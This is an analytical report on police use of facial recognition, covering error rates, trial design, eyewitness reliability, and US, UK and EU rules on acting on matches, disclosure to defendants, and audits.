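The Home Office says that facial recognition helps police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". That count covers live cameras as well as searches with stored images. Gikay (2026), an academic response to the government's consultation on the technology, says both uses are effective for catching suspects. But neither an arrest total nor the 216,000 searches with a possible match shows how many crimes police solved only because they ran a search, since police might have caught some of the criminals anyway.

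The 14-day comparison has a similar gap. Cases where the software finds a name tend to have a usable picture and a suspect already on file, and some would have been quick to solve without it. A fast identification is also a benefit only if it is correct.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. For non-urgent crimes with a usable still, police could search immediately in half the cases, chosen at random, and wait 14 days in the other half. They would then compare the numbers of crimes solved by day 14, suspects charged and innocent people approached. If police solve 20% of such cases without a search and 25% with one, a trial with about 1,100 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. British police run that many searches in about three days.

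Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry on 25 November into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The government's planned reforms do not yet make clear who will judge this for facial recognition (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

### Are eyewitnesses any better?

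Without a face search, police might circulate the still among officers, publish it, or ask a witness to pick someone from a photo array, all of which depend on fallible people. In real line-ups, witnesses choose a filler roughly a quarter of the time. With five fillers, each is chosen about 5% of the time, and an innocent suspect in an ordinary array would face about the same risk.

Police can count some errors in a line-up because they know every filler is innocent. An ordinary candidate list includes nobody they know to be innocent, so a reviewer's wrong choice looks the same as a correct one.

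Comparing whole investigations with and without a search is more useful than comparing total eyewitness errors with total software errors, because many wrongful arrests, like Dillon's, involved both. A search may reduce errors if it replaces a vague tip from the public, but it may increase them if it puts a close lookalike in front of a witness.

### False alerts from live cameras

Published error figures for live facial recognition look very low. Police in England and Wales used the technology 613 times between 2015 and September 2025 and scanned 13.3 million faces, according to an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise described in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). The figures below come from three deployments.

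| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, five-month trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 |
| Croydon, London, pilot | Almost 500,000 | 1 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Holyhead, Wales, three days in 2025 | 2,038 | 0 | None seen |

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* reports no alerts of any kind at Holyhead, but the system scanned only 2,038 faces, so the true false-alert rate could plausibly be as high as one in 680. The Croydon result comes from a Metropolitan Police press release. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

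Error rates per face look small partly because very few of the people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist. The Australian trial produced 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. If every correct alert led to an arrest, about 7% of alerts were wrong, but the share could be lower because some correct alerts may not have ended in arrest. Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated their error rate.

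A watchlist is also far smaller than a police gallery. The one used for those three days at Holyhead held 1,942 people. Suppose the Australian system had searched a list of 2,000. One false alert per 153,000 faces would then mean one false match in about 307 million comparisons. With the same software, pictures and threshold, a search of the 16.5 million images in the Police National Database would return a false match about once in 19 searches, some 8,000 times the live rate.

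CCTV stills are also usually worse than pictures from a well-placed live camera, so a threshold strict enough to keep false alerts this rare would reject many correct matches. If police lower the threshold or search without one, the error rate for live cameras no longer applies.

Errors in live and retrospective searches also have different consequences. After a live alert, an officer on the spot decides whether to act, and someone wrongly flagged can often clear up the mistake in minutes by showing identification. A retrospective search may send officers to the home of someone who cannot remember what he was doing on the night in question.

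Outsiders can also monitor live use, because police announce it and put up signs. Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, draws on her own tracking of the Metropolitan Police's deployments in her report *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. Nobody outside the police could do the same for searches run on an office computer. Even live figures need careful interpretation, because the biometrics commissioner has seen differences in practice between forces, and a count of false alerts leaves out wanted people the camera missed.

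### Records that would give a true rate

To calculate how often searches lead police to the wrong person, forces would need to keep the following for every search:

- the probe image, the database, the software version and the threshold
- the full candidate list, and whom the reviewer chose, if anyone
- a case number, so that several searches for one suspect count as one case
- every action that followed, from a phone call or a photo array to an arrest
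- the evidence for or against the candidate that did not depend on appearance
- the final finding: the right person, the wrong person or unresolved

The error rate that matters most to the public is then the share of wrong people among everyone police acted against because of a search. Unresolved cases need to be reported separately. In the invented force above, suppose that independent evidence confirmed 900 of the 1,500 people approached and cleared 60, leaving 540 cases unresolved. The error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all 540 were the right person, to 40%, if none were. A force that left out the unresolved cases would report about 6%.

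Police could compile such records without waiting years by randomly selecting 500 past cases in which officers had acted on a candidate and having an independent team trace each one. If ten involved the wrong person and none stayed unresolved, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. To measure misses, police could film volunteers with ordinary shop cameras, put some of their photographs in the gallery, and send stills from the footage through the normal process without telling the reviewers which searches were tests.

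## What do laws, courts and police rules require before a match is acted on?

Police rules differ most on whether officers may arrest someone based only on a face match and a witness's choice from a photo array. Detroit forbids it. Two Florida forces, Jacksonville Beach and Orlando, call a match a lead in their policies and leave officers to decide what else they need before an arrest.

Some rules allow a search only for certain crimes. In Detroit, these are homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion. Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024) has a longer list, which includes stalking and weapons offences but not ordinary theft. An officer in either place could not normally search with a still of the perfume thief. These limits reduce wrong matches by reducing searches, but they don't make each match more reliable.

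Detroit's rules come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the settlement in full. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the police may not weaken the rules before then.

### Is the image good enough to search?

A minimum standard for probe images would prevent some misses and, where police search without a strict threshold, some false candidates. Neither Detroit nor Maryland sets a numerical one, such as a minimum distance between the eyes. In Detroit, an examiner must describe the image's quality on a form before searching, and must refuse the request if the image is "unsuitable for Facial Recognition". If the search produces a lead, the examiner's report must show the original image beside any enhanced version and list defects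 such as low light or a partly hidden face.

Letting examiners decide whether an image is suitable has an advantage over a fixed quality score, which can reject images that good software could still match. But examiners may disagree about what is unsuitable, and one under pressure to solve a murder may accept very poor images.

Maryland's law has no test for image quality, but it bans searches with a sketch or "manually produced image". Sketch searches rarely found the right person. It is unclear whether a face restored by generative software counts as manually produced.

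Detroit also bans face recognition on recorded video and allows it only on still images, including stills taken from video. As written, the ban also excludes software that combines the frames of a track, which can improve results with poor footage.

Even a strict quality rule cannot catch a false match when the culprit isn't in the gallery. Detroit's lead report must therefore carry a warning that any result "will always be false" in that case.

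### What evidence do police need besides the match?

Many rules forbid police from relying on a match alone. Such a rule would not have prevented Robert Dillon's arrest, because the manager had also picked him from a photo array.

In Maryland, a match can help to establish probable cause only with "additional, independently obtained evidence", but the law doesn't specify whether a witness's choice from a photo array qualifies. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police not to count such a choice as independent evidence in their model policy, which sets the minimum standards for every force that uses the technology. *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy*, a *Baltimore Sun* article reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the police did not make this change. Nathan Freed Wessler of the national ACLU criticized the policy as just a summary of state law.

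Two other common rules for photo arrays address smaller problems. Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, may not show a witness the photograph that the search returned. This helps if the resemblance depends on the angle or expression in that photograph, but a lookalike usually looks similar in other pictures too. The Maryland State Police's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) bars officers from telling a witness beforehand that software picked out a suspect. This prevents that information from biasing the witness's choice, but the witness can still honestly mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

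Indiana's law is stricter. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police from holding a line-up after a match unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The Dillon *First Amended Complaint* describes the law as a ban on arrests based only on a match and a line-up, but the restriction applies before the line-up. The law took effect in July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

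Acting at that stage is sensible, because a witness who has confidently picked a lookalike is hard to ignore. An earlier version of the bill, as summarized by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025), also allowed a court to exclude an identification if police broke the line-up rules. But the section on face recognition does not specify how strong the other evidence must be, so an officer might argue that living near the shop is enough.

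Detroit restricts both the use of a photo array after a match and the arrest that may follow. Before a photo array, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence independent of the match connects the suspect with the crime. Only someone who saw the culprit in person can be the witness, which would have excluded the contractor who picked Williams after watching a video. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect must present the photographs one at a time, and the other people pictured must fit the witness's description of the culprit. If the witness picks the suspect, police still need further independent evidence to make an arrest or request a warrant.

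The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls an array based only on a match a "rigged lineup".

The Detroit rules may have a loophole. Their examples of further evidence include "eyewitness testimony" as well as phone data and DNA, and the approval form has a box for witness statements. A colleague's statement that the suspect was in the shop that day would be useful independent evidence, but an officer could tick the same box for a statement that he looks like the man in the video, which would not be independent evidence.

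The European Union's AI Act bars police from relying solely on the output of after-the-event biometric identification to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This leaves much the same gap as Maryland's rule. The ban was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the Act's rules for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Photo array based on a match alone | Arrest based on a match and a photo array |
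|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police order | Not restricted | Not clearly barred |
| EU AI Act | Not restricted | Not clearly barred |
| Maryland law | Not restricted | Depends on whether the array counts as independent |
| Indiana law | Barred | Not directly restricted, but the array needs other evidence |
| Detroit police rules | Barred | Barred |

Under the Indiana or Detroit rule, the officer would have needed evidence against Dillon other than his face before showing the manager his photograph, but according to the complaint the officer had none.

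### Who has to check the match?

Maryland requires one trained person to verify a result independently before police use it for any purpose. Detroit requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign each lead. A second reviewer can catch a careless comparison but is less likely to notice when the match is only a close lookalike.

The AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate. A country could therefore let police act on a match without the second check, even though a mistake can put someone in jail.

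Detroit's rules do not require the second examiner to work without knowing the first examiner's choice. Such a requirement would make the check more independent, and without it, adding sign-offs may not help much. After Williams's arrest, the department adopted a policy with three sign-offs, according to a police statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

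Two newer requirements look more useful. The lead report must state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database, and their dates. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, he may just look like the culprit in that picture, as Williams may have in his expired licence photograph.

Two senior officers must also approve any arrest or warrant request that follows a lead. They do not need to be good at comparing faces, because they can ask what connects the suspect with the place and refuse if the only evidence is a photograph.

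### What does a judge have to know?

Detroit's officers must attach the lead report to any request for a warrant for the person it names. A prosecutor or judge can then see how poor the image was and read that the result is not a positive identification. They could tell from the report if the application overstated a weak match, but not if it left out evidence in the suspect's favour, such as the plate search in Dillon's case.

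Elsewhere in the United States, a defendant usually has to challenge a misleading warrant application after the search or arrest. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, the defendant must show that an officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then sets the statement aside and decides whether the rest of the application still justifies the warrant. A defendant can also challenge a misleading omission if the missing fact would have changed the outcome.

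In a Cleveland murder case, street cameras recorded a man shooting another man in the back in February 2024. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw someone leave the area of a building near the scene. The person's build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the shooter's. The detectives took stills of him from a shop's video and sent them to a regional police intelligence centre. The centre used the face-search program Clearview AI and returned the name of Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole at an apartment in that building.

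In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), the Ohio Court of Appeals quotes the detective's application for a search warrant. The detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the centre, but did not mention face recognition or the centre's disclaimer, which described results as leads and barred their use in court filings. Police searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black tracksuit.

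The trial judge excluded this evidence in January 2025. The appeal court reversed that decision in September because the judge had not ruled on whether the application contained false or misleading statements or omissions. It sent the case back without deciding whether police must tell judges about a face search.

The state appealed again, and the ACLU and other groups filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) in April. According to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), the second appeal is expected to test that question. The appeal was still undecided in June.

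Tolbert's case is a difficult test because police had other reasons to suspect him. The match supplied his name and led detectives to the exact apartment, but they had already connected him with the building. A court might find that a fuller application would still have justified the search. Dillon has a stronger argument because his appearance was the only evidence that placed him in Jacksonville Beach.

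Some laws require authorisation for the search itself. The AI Act requires police to get this from a judge or another independent authority, within 48 hours at the latest, for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. But it exempts the first identification of a potential suspect if objective and verifiable facts link the search directly to the offence. A search with a CCTV still of an unknown thief could well fall under this exemption.

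Montana's 2023 law requires probable cause that the unknown person in the image committed a crime, or was a victim or witness, as Arizmendi explains in *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance*. The law has separate exceptions for missing and dead people. Such conditions can prevent a search for someone at a lawful protest, but they cannot detect a wrong match because they apply before any faces are compared.

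### What does the defence receive?

A defendant can't easily show why a match is wrong without the probe image and the candidate list. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court upheld Willie Allen Lynch's conviction although prosecutors had not given him the other candidates' photographs. Lynch could hardly have shown that those people resembled him without seeing the photographs, but the court reasoned that because he had not shown this, he had not shown that the photographs would have helped his defence.

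A New Jersey appeal court took a different view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery, a face search using grainy surveillance footage had returned Francisco Arteaga's mugshot. Police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. The court ordered the state to hand over 13 items, including the software's source code. Its reasons, quoted in *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision* from the national association of defence lawyers (NACDL), were that the technology was new, people had a part in producing the images, and no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable as evidence.

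The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed that ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). An informant had watched CCTV footage from near a murder and given police the Instagram account of a man in it. Police searched with the man's profile picture, not a CCTV still. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates; in another, the top five results were all photographs of him. Nobody identified him as the gunman, and the state police could find no record of a search request in the case.

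Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because it had only been an "investigatory tool" and they would not use it at trial. The judges unanimously disagreed, ruling that the state had to identify the software and materials used and disclose how it had used them. Miles could then question the witnesses who recognised him, criticise the investigation or suggest that another candidate was guilty. The court called such basic information the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases", but rejected a fixed list of 13 items. It left the question of source code until Miles could say whether he needed it.

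This order of priority is reasonable because a defence expert can use the probe image, the settings and the candidate list to judge the particular search, while source code alone would not show who else looked like the suspect. The ruling also prevents police from using the "lead only" rule to hide a search. Without the ruling, a defendant may never learn that a match started the case if the match is not used as evidence at trial.

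Maryland requires prosecutors to disclose the name of every system used, the databases and all results "that led to further investigative action". That wording may exclude candidates whom police never pursued, such as those whose photographs Lynch wanted. The state generally bars prosecutors from using a match as evidence at trial. Berman (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* that an appeal court recently held a match inadmissible because prosecutors disclosed it late and did not establish an adequate basis for it.

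Detroit police must give their forms to the prosecutor in any case that leads to charges, even if the search played only a small part. The defence may then be able to get the forms. This does not help someone whom police questioned but never charged.

### Records and audits

Good records can show whether a police force regularly searches with bad images or skips the required checks. Detroit's police must give a civilian board a weekly report of their searches and how many produced leads. They must also keep a log of each search, but only for a year, which is too short for wrongful arrests that take years to become public.

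Maryland police agencies must audit their compliance every year, keep the audit material for at least three years and publish their number of searches. For 2024, six agencies reported 86 searches and 49 possible matches, according to Berman. The law does not require agencies to count how often they pursued the wrong person, so the reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The Detroit settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a face search. Where police had relied only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, they had to notify the prosecutor. The audit could uncover wrongful arrests that nobody has reported. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings.

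Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has audited five police forces. According to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), it examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police and called on all forces to test routinely for bias. The five audits led to 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. The ICO wanted clearer records of where images come from and checks that the systems are accurate. It also told forces not to keep images used for retrospective searches longer than necessary.

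The AI Act will require European police to document each use in the case file and submit annual reports to regulators.

### Have police followed "lead only" rules?

Written warnings have often failed to stop the arrests they were meant to prevent. Police policies in Orlando and Jacksonville Beach, in almost the same words, require officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination" and not solely on a search result. In 2025, Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess after a face search and a photo array. Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* reports that police had relied on a decades-old mugshot and that a hotel employee picked him out. The state attorney dropped the case.

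Officers could claim to have followed both policies because a witness had also picked each man, so the policies' wording was part of the problem. The Jacksonville Beach order also gave no guidance on how to judge an image or who should review a warrant application. In Britain, inspectors found that some investigators did not know the rule.

These cases do not show how often officers ignore the rules, because nobody counts the times an officer checked an alibi after a search and dropped the lead.

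Detroit's binding rules seem to have led police to run fewer searches. The department ran 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. BridgeDetroit reports a 91% fall from 2023 to 2025, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the new policy. The share of searches that produced a lead also fell, from 60% of 115 requests in 2020 to one of nine in 2025, though nine searches are too few to show a trend.

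It is less clear whether the public is better off. Fewer searches should mean fewer wrong matches. But the police have no figures on how many arrests or convictions came from face searches, so nobody can say how many violent crimes went unsolved because officers searched less.

### Ban it, regulate it or leave it to the police?

According to the Dillon complaint, at least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the fall in Detroit's searches but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero", because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. In Britain, Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban on most uses and tight limits on the rest.

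Better software would weaken Wadood's argument about accuracy, but it would not answer the objection that police should not be able to identify anyone from a photograph. It might strengthen that objection. People who make it have little reason to accept a second examiner or a better form as a compromise.

A ban on face recognition would prevent arrests that start with a false match, but police would still rely on witnesses and tips, which also produce errors. They would also lose some correct identifications. The Michigan State Police warn that examiners would have to compare images manually, which would be slow and expensive. Nicholas Picerno, a police captain in Montgomery County, told the *Sun* that a face recognition search had cleared a man whom members of the public had wrongly identified.

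A rule that specifies what officers need before a photo array is easier to follow than a general warning, and a supervisor or court can check whether officers followed it. Some police agencies, such as the Pinellas sheriff's office, consider a general warning sufficient if officers obey it, but that position is hard to defend after the repeated arrests in Florida and Detroit.

The British government now also wants binding rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law with specific powers and duties, and a single independent oversight body. The Home Office says this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. A statutory code of practice will set standards, and police technologies will need independent tests for bias.

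Campaigners had asked for legislation. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that face recognition spread through police forces without a specific law to govern it. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants rules that apply to any tool that identifies or matches people, whatever its technology. Such rules could cover software that tracks people by their clothes and build, which many American face-recognition laws don't cover. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting general safeguards in an act of Parliament and the details in secondary rules, which are quicker to change.

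The plan is still vague about retrospective searches, which use stored images. One proposed test would allow police to use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This test suits live cameras but not searches with last week's CCTV. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked which safeguards would be in the law, which would be left to the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The government has not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. For retrospective searches, the bill or the code would need to settle whether an officer may show a witness a photograph that only the software has connected with the crime.
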